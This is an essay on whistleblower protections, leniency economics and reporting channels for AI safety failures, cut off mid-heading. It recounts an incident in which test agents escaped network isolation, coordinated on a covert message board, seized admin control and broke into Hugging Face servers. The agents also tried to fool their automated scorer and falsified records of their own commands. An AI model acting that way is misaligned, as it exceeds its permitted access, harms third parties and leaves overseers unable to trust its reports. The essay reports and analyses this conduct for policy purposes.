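# Protected Channels for Reporting Unsafe AI Behaviour, and Their Limits

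## Why model failures go unreported, and what a protected channel can protect

A protected reporting channel lets someone who knows of a safety failure tell a person able to act on it, with a promise that the report will not lead to certain consequences. The promise might be that an employer will not dismiss the person who reports, or that a regulator will not fine a company based on the company's own report. Airlines and hospitals have used such channels for decades, but in artificial intelligence they are new and patchy. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) found no widely adopted system for collecting near misses, meaning events that could have caused serious harm but did not, although mature high-risk industries collect them routinely.

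The first argument for such channels in AI is that staff at frontier developers see evidence that users don't. A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models, though statutes set their own thresholds. Its staff watch a model during training, test it with safeguards switched off to learn what it can do, and run research prototypes that never reach a customer. They can also read the model's chain of thought, the working notes it writes before it acts. Automated monitoring inside the company helps but leaves gaps. Sidhu and colleagues cite an analysis of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. Those incidents happened in running products, so the figure applies only loosely to misbehaviour in tests.

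### The Hugging Face incident of July 2026

An incident in the summer of 2026 shows how much more insiders can see than outsiders. OpenAI was testing agents (models that work on their own with software tools over many steps) on ExploitGym, a benchmark that asks a model to break into a piece of software through a specified flaw. OpenAI meant to isolate the agents from each other and from the internet, but both barriers failed. Between 11 and 13 July, agents broke into production servers at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. A research prototype did most of this. Only a small number of OpenAI staff used it, and the company never intended to release it.

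People at OpenAI had seen parts of this for more than six weeks, according to the company's technical report of August 2026. In late May, an internal team observed an agent using a message board that agents had improvised inside Artifactory, the software package store their test environments shared. The team also saw agents reaching the internet where OpenAI had forbidden it. On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert, and responders traced it to an ExploitGym run that was using Artifactory as a message board and as a way through the network. The on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop. On 4 July, the volume of agent activity knocked Artifactory offline. The next day, responders found that agents had gained administrator-level control of it. The responders took it down and closed the holes they knew about. Cyber evaluations resumed on 7 July, and agents were back on the internet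 on 8 July.

The leaders who handled the July outage did not know about the message board, although at least two groups of their colleagues did, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a summary published with the technical report.

The victim, Hugging Face, was the first to disclose the intrusion. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), dated 16 July, said that the company's own systems had caught the intrusion and that it had already told law enforcement. Its staff had more than 17,000 logged events and could reconstruct what the attacker had done, but they could not tell whose model it was. On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data. Two days later another internal alert set off a proper investigation, and on 20 July OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that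 the agents had stored on an outside service. The two companies compared their findings, and OpenAI disclosed the incident publicly on 21 July.

OpenAI then let in an outside evaluator, an independent organisation that a developer allows to test its models or investigate its incidents. The evaluator was METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do. Two METR staff and one researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, which they valued at roughly $400,000. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports their findings.

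METR adds that roughly 1,200 agents had posted over 70,000 messages and files on the main board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. OpenAI's technical report describes agents looking for solutions to their tasks, but METR concluded that the agents mostly wanted to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could fool it, and that many had already decided their task was impossible. OpenAI's shorter summary is closer to METR's reading. METR also found at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of those it examined, in which agents had falsified part of the record of their own commands, always in what looked like small trials. OpenAI wrote that none of the tampering it observed had affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. That is hard to reconcile with METR's finding, and METR had not read OpenAI's report before publishing.

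OpenAI set the period of METR's investigation, 26 June to 13 July, and the two sides agreed to leave out the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards and the quality of its own investigation. The public therefore has mainly OpenAI's word on who noticed what in May and why it went no further. OpenAI could also redact any non-public information beyond the broad terms of the engagement. METR states that, except where its text notes otherwise, the redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions. It also admits in a footnote that worry about discouraging companies from inviting investigators in future influenced judgement calls in the drafting. METR stands by its findings, but an investigator who depends on companies' invitations has a reason to soften criticism of them.

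### What keeps people quiet

The team that saw the message board in May may have thought it minor, or may have told people who did not run incident response. OpenAI was still reviewing this in August. Either way, the team seems to have doubted that the matter was serious, which is the most ordinary reason for silence, and nothing in OpenAI's account suggests fear. Agents under test often cheat and stray from their tasks, usually without serious consequences. OpenAI concedes that such behaviour does not always fit the established categories of safety or security incident. The law gives an uncertain engineer little help. Sidhu and colleagues point out that the European Union's definition of a serious incident rests mainly on harm that has already happened, while California's also covers some deception by a model before any harm.

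As a remedy, OpenAI now expects teams that receive a severe alert to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. This rule might well have stopped the June run, and it requires no legal protection for anyone.

Other people do report concerns, but nothing changes. The New York Times' *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn't Doing Enough About Security*, published in September 2026, reports that two OpenAI employees emailed top executives months before the breach to warn that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives replied that testing had to move quickly to keep the releases on time, and the employees say no new security measures followed. An OpenAI spokesman said the company takes such concerns seriously and has internal channels for them. If the employees' account is accurate, a colleague who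 saw this happen would have concluded that raising a concern takes effort and changes nothing, even when it reaches top executives. A rule against firing people who raise concerns would not have changed that colleague's mind.

Some failures go unreported because people fear for their jobs, and this is the fear that most whistleblower law addresses. Retaliation means dismissal, demotion, legal threats or other harm that someone suffers because they reported. Staff at an AI company can lose much more than a salary, because they often take part of their pay in shares that they earn over several years and may forfeit if they leave early. *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (The Indian Express, 2026) reported that three safety researchers whom OpenAI dismissed in the autumn of 2026 warned that their former colleagues were now afraid, while the company denied that the dismissals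 had anything to do with safety concerns. Whichever side is right, people decide whether to report based on what they believe will happen to them.

Confidentiality agreements also discourage reporting. They typically cover test results, unreleased models and internal tools, which is nearly everything an insider would have to describe to be believed. Loyalty probably matters a good deal too, though it is harder to document. Reporting a failed test often exposes a colleague's mistake, and someone who joined a developer because they thought it more careful than its rivals may feel that embarrassing it would help those rivals.

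The company also has its own reasons not to report failures. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that within weeks of the breach, the Alabama attorney general's office had subpoenaed OpenAI and other states' attorneys general had asked it to preserve internal documents. A frank memo saying that staff knew of a problem in May would help an opposing lawyer, so a company that expects lawsuits and fines has reason to discourage such memos or have lawyers soften them. OpenAI did publish an admission that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", but only after the victim had gone public and investigators on both sides had matched the evidence. The admission is therefore weak evidence of what a company would volunteer if nobody else knew.

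The reasons model failures go unreported call for different remedies. A ban on retaliation helps an engineer who fears for her job, but not one who has no such fear and is unsure whether to report. Keeping reports out of court may make a company's lawyers more willing to allow them, but it may not give the employee any more protection.

### The person, the report and the underlying facts

Protection can apply to three things, the first of which is the person who makes the report. If an engineer tells a regulator that an AI agent broke into another firm's server, the law forbids her employer to dismiss her for it. Protecting her doesn't weaken anyone else's claim. The regulator can still fine the employer, the other firm can still sue, and both can demand the server logs.

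Suppose the developer's safety team writes a candid memo about the same break-in, and a court rules that the developer may withhold it. The other firm cannot obtain the memo, including any conclusions about causes and blame. It can normally still obtain the logs, and its lawyers can question the engineer under oath about what she saw on her screen, because she knew that before anyone wrote the memo.

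The underlying facts are the events, logs and records that exist whether or not anyone wrote a report about them. If the developer attaches the server logs to its memo and successfully claims that the whole bundle is secret, the injured firm is worse off than if nobody had reported anything. Any protection should avoid this outcome, and a usable test is whether the piece of evidence would have been available if no one had made a report.

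The argument for treating the three differently is that protection does more for some than for others. People write less, and more vaguely, when they expect their words to be read out in court. A server records its traffic either way, so keeping the log secret does little to make it more candid. If logs are unprotected, a company might keep fewer of them, or never run the review that would find the bad ones. I think a duty to preserve records would address the first worry better than a right to hide them. The second is a real argument for protecting the review, though not the logs.

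The distinction between the facts and the report about them works less well in practice than it sounds, because the facts can be of little use without someone's account of them. The dump of the part of Artifactory that held the agents' main message board contained about 20 million files and directories. METR's team worked from roughly 1.2 million of these, mostly fragments of files, and had to rely on AI agents that made errors for much of the reading. An injured firm with a right to the records but not to the report would have to start from that dump. Records can also be lost or altered. OpenAI's July rebuild of Artifactory cleared the earlier message board from the live system, though the company had preserved the old storage. Automatic resets removed pieces of many transcripts, and some agents tampered with theirs.

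The devices that shield a person or a report have names that people often use loosely. The definitions below are the strict ones.

| Term | Meaning | What it shields |
|---|---|---|
| Protected disclosure | A report that the law shields its maker from punishment for, if it meets set conditions on topic, recipient and belief | The person |
| Anonymous report | A report whose recipient does not know who made it | The person |
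| Confidential report | A report whose recipient knows who made it and must not tell others | The person |
| De-identification | Removing from a report the details that would reveal the person or company behind it | The person, the company or both |
| Limited immunity | A promise to waive or reduce the penalty for a reported breach, under stated conditions and with stated exceptions | Whoever committed the breach |
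| Use restriction | A rule that the recipient may read a report but not use it for a named purpose, such as a fine or a lawsuit | The report |
| Privilege | A legal right to refuse to hand over a document or testimony in litigation | The report, and talk about it |
| Inadmissibility | A rule that nobody may show a document to a court as evidence, even if the other side has it | The report |
| Public-records exemption | A rule that lets a government body withhold a report from people who request official documents | The report |

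None of these has to apply to the underlying facts, although a badly drafted rule can. When an AI system raises the concern, the corresponding term is an escalation channel, a way for the system to pass the concern to a human authorised to act on it.

### A hypothetical case

Suppose that an engineer at a frontier developer is reading the transcripts of an overnight test and finds that an agent reached a live system belonging to another company. Eight people know, including her. The draft incident report calls the event a configuration error. That is partly true, because someone had set a network rule wrongly, but the draft omits that the agent had looked for a way out. The engineer cannot tell whether the agent changed anything on the other company's system, and that company does not know about the access. Her contract forbids her to discuss test results with outsiders, and some of her shares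 do not vest for another few months. The colleague who set the rule is a friend, and the company's lawyers have asked to see the draft before it goes any further. The logs would settle most of the questions, but the server deletes them after ninety days.

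## When leniency for reporting weakens deterrence and when it does not

The engineer's employer must also decide whether to tell a regulator that its agent entered another company's system. Suppose the entry broke a law, the fine is $100 million, and the regulator has a one-in-ten chance of finding out without the company's help. If the company stays silent, its expected fine is $10 million, a tenth of $100 million. A company that cares only about its average costs will report if the penalty after reporting is $10 million or less, and stay silent otherwise.

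Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, turned this comparison into a general model of law enforcement. Let p be the probability that the authority catches a wrongdoer who stays silent, s the fine for someone it catches, and r the penalty for someone who reports. A wrongdoer reports if and only if

r ≤ p × s

The same numbers determine whether people break the law in the first place. They do so if they gain at least as much as they expect to pay, which is the smaller of r and p × s.

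If p is 0.1 and s is $100 million, wrongdoers who don't report expect to pay $10 million, so a $20 million penalty after reporting brings no reports but doesn't weaken deterrence. A $9.9 million penalty brings reports and barely weakens deterrence, because a breach must still bring in almost $10 million to be worth committing. A $5 million penalty also brings reports, but it makes every breach worth between $5 million and $10 million profitable. With no penalty after reporting, only lawsuits and repair bills deter those who plan to report. Leniency therefore weakens deterrence when it reduces the penalty below what the wrongdoer would expect to pay without reporting.

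Most AI incidents are closer to accidents than to deliberate breaches, and Kaplow and Shavell note that their analysis also applies to harm that occurs only with some probability. Suppose that better network isolation would cost a developer $1 million and cut the chance of an agent escaping from 40% to 20%. If each escape costs $10 million in expected penalties, the isolation saves an expected $2 million, which is more than it costs. If reporting brings full immunity, the isolation saves nothing in penalties, and the developer would need some other reason to pay for it.

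The discount for reporting can benefit the public without reducing the total collected in fines. Suppose 100 of 1,000 companies have broken a rule, and a regulator inspects one company in ten at random. It catches about ten offenders and collects $1 billion. If all 100 report and pay $10 million each, it collects the same $1 billion and needs only 90 inspections instead of 100 to check the remaining companies at the same rate. Kaplow and Shavell emphasise these saved inspections, and the benefit to cautious people of paying a fixed sum instead of risking a large one. For safety, the larger gain is probably that the regulator learns of 100 incidents instead of ten. Kaplow and Shavell mention a version of this only in a footnote, saying that early word of a toxic spill can help limit the damage.

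Kaplow and Shavell argue that the reduction in penalty for confessing should be large when the police have little evidence and shrink as their case gets stronger. If a rule of this kind had applied to the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI would have received far more leniency for a report in late May, when nobody outside knew of the agents' message board, than for one on 20 July, after the victim had gone public.

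Companies can also confess to something less serious than what they did, as in the draft report that called the agent's escape a configuration error. Suppose the penalty is $4 million for reporting a configuration error and $10 million for reporting an intrusion, and that a company caught lying pays $100 million in total. If the regulator never checked the lesser reports, every company with an intrusion would file one. In Kaplow and Shavell's solution, the regulator checks a share of these reports equal to (R − r) ÷ (S − r), where R is the highest penalty for an honest report, r is the penalty for the lesser one and S is the most that a liar can pay. Here that is 6 ÷ 96, or 6.25%. A company that disguises an intrusion then expects to pay $4 million plus 6.25% of the remaining $96 million, which is $10 million, so it gains nothing by lying. The regulator checks a larger share, 10%, of companies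 that report nothing.

In the model everyone reports, but in practice some do not. Kaplow and Shavell suggest that this is because discounts are often too small, some people underestimate the risk of getting caught or do not realise they have broken a rule, and others know that their own breach is unusually hard to detect. A company in this last group that puts its chance of detection at 2% expects to pay $2 million if it stays silent, so it will ignore an offer to settle for $10 million. The regulator could attract it by cutting the penalty to $2 million, but would then also charge only $2 million to companies that had expected to pay $10 million.

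### The incentive not to look

A company can report only the misconduct it knows about, and finding misconduct can be expensive. *Controlling Corporate Misconduct* (Arlen and Kraakman, 1997) shows why a company that is liable for everything its employees do may prefer not to investigate them. An investigation discourages some misconduct, which lowers the company's expected fines. But it also creates evidence of the misconduct that still happens, which the government may obtain by subpoena or from the company's own staff.

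In one example, five employees break the law if the company does not monitor them, and the government has a one in five chance of detecting each breach. If the company monitors, only three employees break the law, but the chance of detection rises to one in two. With a fine of $100 million per breach, the company expects to pay $100 million in fines if it does not monitor (5 × 1/5 × $100 million) and $150 million if it does (3 × 1/2 × $100 million), plus the cost of monitoring. A higher fine widens the gap. The company therefore does better financially by not monitoring, even though monitoring would prevent two breaches.

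The result is different in another of their examples, where monitoring reduces the breaches to two and raises the probability of detection only to one in three. Expected fines then fall by a third, so the company will monitor if doing so costs little enough. Its incentive is still too weak, because monitoring prevents three-fifths of the harm but saves the company only one-third of its fines.

The law can remove the penalty for monitoring in several ways, and a second calculation helps to compare them. In the earlier example, the company has five breaches without monitoring and three with it. If each breach does $20 million of harm to other people and monitoring costs $10 million, society as a whole loses $100 million without monitoring (5 × $20 million) and $70 million with it (3 × $20 million, plus $10 million), so the company ought to monitor.

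| Rule | Company's expected cost if it does not look | Company's expected cost if it looks |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed fine of $100 million | $100 million | $160 million |
| Use restriction: the regulator may not use the findings against the company | $100 million | $70 million |
| Privilege: nobody outside may obtain the findings | $100 million | $90 million, if monitoring now prevents only one breach |
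| Reduced penalty: $40 million for a company that looks and reports | $100 million | $70 million |

Under a use restriction, the probability of a fine stays at one in five however hard the company looks for breaches, so three breaches cost it $60 million in expected fines. Arlen and Kraakman favour this in principle, because prosecutors can still use the findings against the employees responsible. They doubt that it can work, because companies would have to believe that officials who had read about a breach would ignore what they knew and build a case from independent evidence.

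The table quantifies this doubt. If the report helps the regulator find independent evidence, and the probability of a fine rises above 30%, the company is better off not looking. This is a problem for anyone who wants to protect reports while leaving the underlying facts open. The more easily the regulator can use a report to find the server logs, the less the restriction is worth to the company that wrote the report.

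A privilege is more dependable for the company, but it hides the findings from prosecutors pursuing individual employees. Those employees have less to fear, so monitoring deters fewer of them. The figure of $90 million assumes that monitoring stops one breach instead of two. If it stopped none, it would cost the company $110 million, and the company would go back to not monitoring, because a privilege only removes a reason not to investigate.

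Arlen and Kraakman prefer to reduce the penalty, though not to zero, for companies that monitor, investigate and report, and to keep it high for those that do not. Some harm happens despite every reasonable precaution, and a company that never pays for this harm will do too much of whatever causes it. A developer with full immunity for well-monitored tests, for instance, might run dangerous tests more often. In the example, one in two breaches is detected, so with a reduced fine of $40 million the company expects to pay $20 million per breach, which equals the harm each breach does.

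The reduced penalty must also give the company a reason to report after it finds a breach, when monitoring can no longer prevent it. Reporting costs $40 million. If the government has an 80% chance of discovering a breach the company already knows about, the figure Arlen and Kraakman use, silence has an expected cost of $80 million and the company reports. If the chance is only 10%, the expected cost of silence is $10 million and the company does not report. This is Kaplow and Shavell's inequality again. At a 10% chance of discovery, a regulator would have to raise the fine for concealment from $100 million to $400 million to make the company indifferent.

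### Environmental audits

American environmental law adopted both kinds of remedy in the 1990s. An environmental audit is a company's own check on whether it complies with pollution rules. By the end of 1996, according to Arlen and Kraakman, at least 18 states had given such audits some form of privilege. The statutes generally kept the audit report out of civil, criminal and administrative proceedings if the company promptly reported and corrected any violation it found. The protection could also cover notes, photographs and surveys made for the audit. This comes close to protecting the facts themselves, since a photograph of a leaking drum may be the best record of the leak.

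The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) chose leniency instead. Under its 1995 policy, it generally would not seek criminal charges against companies that took appropriate steps to deter, report and correct violations. Some states offered companies both immunity from prosecution and a privilege.

Arlen and Kraakman thought the privileges were worse than a well-designed system of reduced penalties. Under the privileges, regulators would have to spend money rediscovering what the company already knew, and individual polluters would be harder to prosecute. Since the privilege covered audits but not other kinds of monitoring, companies would also put too much of their effort into audits. And because regulators would win fewer cases, each fine would have to be larger to deter anyone, perhaps larger than the company could pay. Arlen and Kraakman did defend the privileges against one objection,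 from the law professor David Dana, that companies would shift money from preventing violations to auditing for them. They replied that companies were auditing too little to begin with, so more auditing would be a gain.

All of this is theory, because Arlen and Kraakman compared the incentives that the laws created and did not measure whether companies in states with a privilege found, disclosed or corrected more violations than companies elsewhere. The spread of the privileges shows that legislators found the case for them persuasive, but not that the privileges worked.

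A count of disclosures would not settle the question either. Disclosures might rise because companies were looking harder for violations, or because they were reporting minor paperwork violations to earn goodwill. A state might also have changed how often it inspected around the time it passed its privilege. A more convincing test would compare what independent inspectors found at similar plants before and after the law changed, in states that changed it and states that did not. If leniency works, inspectors should find fewer serious undisclosed violations. If it mostly gives companies a cheap way to settle, disclosures should rise while pollution stays the same.

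### Why immunity for the company does little for the employee

The engineer in the hypothetical case makes a different calculation from her employer's. Suppose she has $300,000 of unvested shares and thinks she has a one-in-four chance of losing her job if she speaks up. Her expected loss is $75,000, before counting the harm to her friend or to her career. Cutting the company's fine from $100 million to nothing does not directly change that loss, because she never expected to pay the fine.

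Leniency for the company can still help or hurt her indirectly. A company that earns a discount by reporting has a reason to welcome bad news from its staff. But if the discount goes only to companies that report before the government finds out, an employee who contacts the regulator first may cost her employer tens of millions of dollars, and it may resent her more as a result. The colleague who set the network rule wrongly may be worse off too, since a company can improve its standing with a regulator by identifying who was at fault. Aviation reporting schemes deal with this by offering leniency to the individual who reports.

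Arlen and Kraakman point out that if a company gets a discount only when it both monitors and reports, it may give up on monitoring as well if it suspects that its staff will not pass on what they find. They propose giving partial credit for monitoring and for reporting.

Protecting employees strengthens the arrangement because it raises p. Suppose each of the eight people who know about the intrusion has a one-in-twenty chance of telling the regulator, independently of the others. The chance that at least one does is about 34%. Together with the regulator's own one-in-ten chance of finding out, that brings p to about 40%, and the expected fine for silence to about $40 million. The regulator could now fine the company almost $40 million when it comes forward, instead of $10 million, and still get the report. Assuming independence overstates p, since people on one team tend to share the same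 reasons for keeping quiet. A company might also respond by letting fewer people see its test results.

### Where the models fit AI badly

Nobody knows p, the probability of detection, for AI failures. Even in established fields, Arlen and Kraakman expect courts to struggle to estimate it, partly because courts see only cases that somebody detected, which makes detection look more likely than it was. A regulator that overestimates p in this way will set the penalty for those who report too high and receive few reports.

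The probability of discovery must also differ greatly between kinds of failure. An agent that breaks into another company's servers leaves a victim who may notice, as Hugging Face did. A near miss inside a test usually has no victim, and the regulator's chance of hearing about it might be one in two hundred. A $100 million fine would then have an expected value of only $500,000, so waiving it for companies that report gives up very little deterrence. This is the best argument from the models for full immunity, and it applies much better to near misses than to incidents that have already hurt someone. The argument weakens as employee reports make near misses easier to discover.

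The harm may also exceed any fine a company could pay. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) warned in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* that powerful AI without proper safeguards could cause severe and possibly irreversible harm, though they noted that experts disagree about how likely this is. If an accident would do $50 billion of damage and the regulator had a one-in-ten chance of tracing it, the fine would have to be $500 billion to match the harm on average. Ordinary companies already run into this limit. Arlen and Kraakman cite a finding that 35.7% of organisations convicted of US federal crimes between 1984 and 1990 could not afford to compensate for the harm they had caused.

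Current fines may be too low to deter a company even when it could afford to pay more. The US sentencing guidelines for organisations, as Arlen and Kraakman described them in 1997, allowed a fine of two to four times a base amount that often reflected the harm. If the chance of detection is one in ten, a fine of four times the harm gives an expected fine of only 40% of the harm. Kaplow and Shavell's main results do not require the maximum fine to cover the harm, and a well-chosen discount for reporting still preserves whatever deterrence exists, but it cannot make up for a fine that is too low. They suggest supplementing a limited fine by threatening prison for those who conceal a breach. If the threat works, people report and the state rarely has to imprison anyone. US law already allows imprisonment for failing to report certain releases of hazardous substances.

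The most basic difficulty with leniency is that many dangerous AI behaviours break no law. If no rule forbids a model from deceiving its testers, the regulator has no fine to reduce when a company reports the deception. The company may still lose a lot by reporting. Suppose a report would lead to lawsuits costing $15 million, and the same lawsuits have a one-in-ten chance of happening if the company stays silent. Silence would cost the company $1.5 million on average and reporting would cost it $15 million, so immunity from fines would not change its decision.

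Lawmakers could make reporting mandatory and punish those who don't report. With the same one-in-ten chance of detection, the fine for concealment would have to be $135 million for the company to be as well off reporting as staying silent. Lawmakers could instead reduce the $15 million by restricting how plaintiffs may use the report, but some of the company's saving would then come at the expense of the people it had injured.

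## Protecting employees who report from retaliation

If a company dismisses, demotes or threatens an employee for reporting a problem covered by a law against retaliation, she can ask a court or a labour agency for her job back, money, or both. She usually gets these only after the company has harmed her. The law therefore encourages reports only if employees expect to win their cases, or if companies expect to lose and so don't retaliate.

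Protection from retaliation covers only the employee who reports, so regulators and courts can still use her report and all the underlying facts. The company loses only its freedom to punish her for reporting, but it may have to keep someone it would rather dismiss, or answer an investigation that began with a mistaken report.

Good evidence that such laws bring out more reports is hard to find. Luskin's *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers* cites Justice Department figures showing that whistleblowers' tips accounted for about 70% of the money the US government recovered in civil fraud cases between 1987 and 2023, or nearly $53 billion. Insiders clearly know things the government would otherwise miss. However, the main federal fraud statute also pays informants a share of the money recovered, so the figure cannot separate the effect of protection from the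 effect of payment.

### The three laws and where they stand

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has been in force since January 2026 and adds to a state labour code that already protected employees who report lawbreaking. It requires frontier developers, meaning companies that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, to report serious incidents to the state. Those with annual revenue above $500 million have heavier duties, including publishing safety frameworks. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, a commentary from a think tank on law and AI, could identify only OpenAI and xAI as frontier developers from public information in January 2026.

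The European Union's Whistleblower Directive, adopted in 2019, requires member states to protect people who report breaches of listed EU laws. Article 87 of the EU's AI Act extends this protection to people who report breaches of that Act, and has applied since August 2026. The directive sets minimum standards, so compensation and procedure differ between countries.

*Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) points out that the United States has no general whistleblower statute, and that most protections for private-sector staff cover particular kinds of wrongdoing that AI safety warnings rarely fit. The federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act is still a bill. Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican, introduced it in May 2025 with two other Republicans and three Democrats. A Republican and a Democrat planned a companion bill in the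 House, according to *Senators Coons, Grassley introduce AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), an announcement from Senator Coons's office.

Grassley chairs the Senate Judiciary Committee, but the official record of the U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) shows that the bill went to the Committee on Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions, so he could not bring it forward himself. *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, from Senator Grassley's office, reports that 22 groups wrote to that committee's chairman, Bill Cassidy, in support of the bill. In June 2026 Grassley and the Democrat Chris Coons offered nearly identical text as an amendment to the annual defence bill.

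In late September Grassley asked the Senate to pass the original bill by unanimous consent, which skips the usual vote but can be blocked by any single lawmaker (CBS News, *Senate Democrats block House-passed data center bill aimed at addressing energy costs*). The attempt failed. *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (Legal 500, 2026) described the bill as still pending on 5 November and did not name an objector. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reported that Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills in September, but it is unclear whether Grassley's was one of them.

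*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that lawmakers were still negotiating what to add to the defence bill at the start of December. The whistleblower text might therefore still pass as part of it. If it doesn't, the whistleblower bill will lapse when this Congress ends in early January 2027, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Democrats will then control both chambers, which may help a bill with Democratic sponsors, though Grassley will lose his chairmanship.

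| | California: SB 53 and labour code | Federal bill | EU: directive and AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can report | Any employee for breaches of law; employees with safety duties for catastrophic dangers | Current and former employees; independent contractors | Employees, former staff, applicants, the self-employed, and staff of contractors and suppliers |
| Topics | Breaches of law, including SB 53; specific and substantial dangers from a catastrophic risk | Breaches of federal law; security lapses that expose AI technology to theft; failure to respond appropriately to a substantial and specific danger | Breaches of the AI Act and other listed EU laws, including conduct that defeats their purpose |
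| Belief | Reasonable cause | Reasonable belief | Reasonable grounds |
| Recipients | Government agencies for breaches of law; the Attorney General or a federal authority for catastrophic dangers; managers and colleagues with power to investigate | Regulators, law enforcement, the Attorney General, Congress; managers and colleagues with power to investigate | Internal channels; national and EU authorities |
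| Press or public | Not covered | Not covered | Covered under conditions |
| What the employee must prove | The report contributed to the punishment | The report contributed to the punishment | She reported and then suffered harm |
| What the employer must then prove | It would have acted the same way anyway | It would have acted the same way anyway | It had justified grounds unrelated to the report |
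| Remedies | Court orders, including during the case; legal fees; damages, though SB 53 does not spell them out | Reinstatement, double back pay with interest, damages, legal costs | Compensation and interim relief under national law |
| Fines for retaliation | Up to $10,000 per violation | None | Set by each country |

### Who can report

SB 53 protects every employee who reports a breach of the law, but if a catastrophic danger breaks no law, it protects only "covered employees" who report it. These are employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, which include the theft of a model if it leads to injury or property damage. LawAI notes that a court could read this definition broadly enough to include anyone who works on information security, or narrowly enough to include only the few people who study catastrophic risks.

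The argument for restricting protection to safety staff is that they can best judge a danger. But other staff come across evidence too. During the events that led to the Hugging Face intrusion, the staff who handled the July outage at OpenAI were responding to a software package store that had stopped working. SB 53 would cover them on the broad reading but not on the narrow one. An employee deciding whether to report cannot know which reading a judge will choose.

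California's provisions also leave out contractors, although frontier developers hire them to attack models in search of flaws and even to manage teams. A contractor who works full-time for one company for a long time could argue that she is really an employee, but she would have to win that argument before a court considered whether the company retaliated. SB 53's definition also does not mention former employees, though a company can still retaliate against them, for instance by warning other employers not to hire them. The federal bill expressly covers both former employees and independent contractors.

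Neither American text clearly covers an outside evaluator. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), writing for the non-profit AI Whistleblower Initiative in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, attribute this gap to the fact that a researcher at a testing organisation works for that organisation and has no contract of her own with the developer. Suppose she finds that the developer published only its favourable test results. The developer cannot dismiss her, but it could cut off her employer's access to its models, and her employer might then dismiss her to regain access. Gitau and colleagues would extend the bill to any person or organisation with access to a non-public AI system under a written agreement, and forbid retaliation by any company that can influence that person's work.

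The EU directive covers people who work under a contractor or supplier, as well as the organisations that reporters work for, and it counts the early cancellation of a contract as retaliation. It also protects colleagues and relatives who might suffer for the report. SB 53 does not protect relatives, and LawAI thinks this matters around San Francisco, where both members of a couple often work in AI.

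Many whistleblowers have lost their cases because of how the law defined who was protected. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act protects staff of public companies who report fraud against shareholders. Gitau and colleagues report that more than 1,000 of the first 1,600 complaints under the Act were dismissed, many because the person worked for a subsidiary of the public company. Congress amended the law in 2010 to include subsidiaries, and in 2014 the Supreme Court held that it also protected contractors' employees.

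### Dangers that break no law

In June 2024, 13 current and former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter about the risks of advanced AI. They complained that ordinary whistleblower laws did not help them, because those laws protect reports of illegal conduct and the dangers they feared were not yet illegal. According to Sayidali and colleagues, most American states still limit protection to reports of illegal conduct, although New York does not.

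SB 53 partly fills the gap, but only for catastrophic risks. It defines these as foreseeable and material risks that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of three things: give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; commit a cyberattack or certain serious crimes without meaningful human oversight; or escape the control of its developer or user.

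A serious danger can fall outside this definition. LawAI gives the example of a risk of 49 deaths. A model that might contribute to hundreds of deaths at different times and in different ways may not qualify either, because no single incident would cause them all. A cyberattack that a person directs with a model's help would also not qualify, however much damage it could do. New York's law, by contrast, covers significant harm to even one person.

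The thresholds do not apply to reports that a company has broken SB 53 itself, so the California law is broader than it first appears. Any employee may report that a large developer has broken its own published safety framework or made a materially false statement about catastrophic risk, or that a frontier developer has failed to notify the state of a critical safety incident. Employees can therefore safely report a company for breaking its safety promises, although a developer could respond by promising less.

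The federal bill protects reports about a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security, with no casualty or damage threshold. Federal whistleblower law has used that phrase for decades, and Sayidali and colleagues say that courts have not taken it to require a catastrophe. But the bill also requires that the company failed to respond appropriately to the danger. This spares a company that is already fixing the problem. It also means, as Gitau and colleagues object, that an employee must prove both that the danger existed and that the response was inadequate, while her employer can point to almost any response as a defence. They would delete the requirement.

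The bill covers breaches of federal law but not state law. Suppose a frontier developer employs an engineer in Texas under a Texan contract. SB 53 binds the developer, but California's labour code does not govern her employment. If she reports that the company has broken SB 53, the federal bill would not protect her either, unless the same facts showed a breach of federal law or a substantial and specific danger. Gitau and colleagues would extend the bill to cover breaches of state AI laws. Luskin would add breaches of a company's own safety procedures, such as the rushed testing that OpenAI employees alleged before the release of GPT-4 Omni in 2024.

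The EU directive covers only breaches of law and conduct that defeats a law's purpose. The AI Act makes up for much of this limit by requiring developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, so an employee can report a neglected danger as a breach of that duty. But the Act exempts most research and testing before a model's release, which is when staff at a frontier developer may see its most worrying behaviour.

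### How sure a reporter must be

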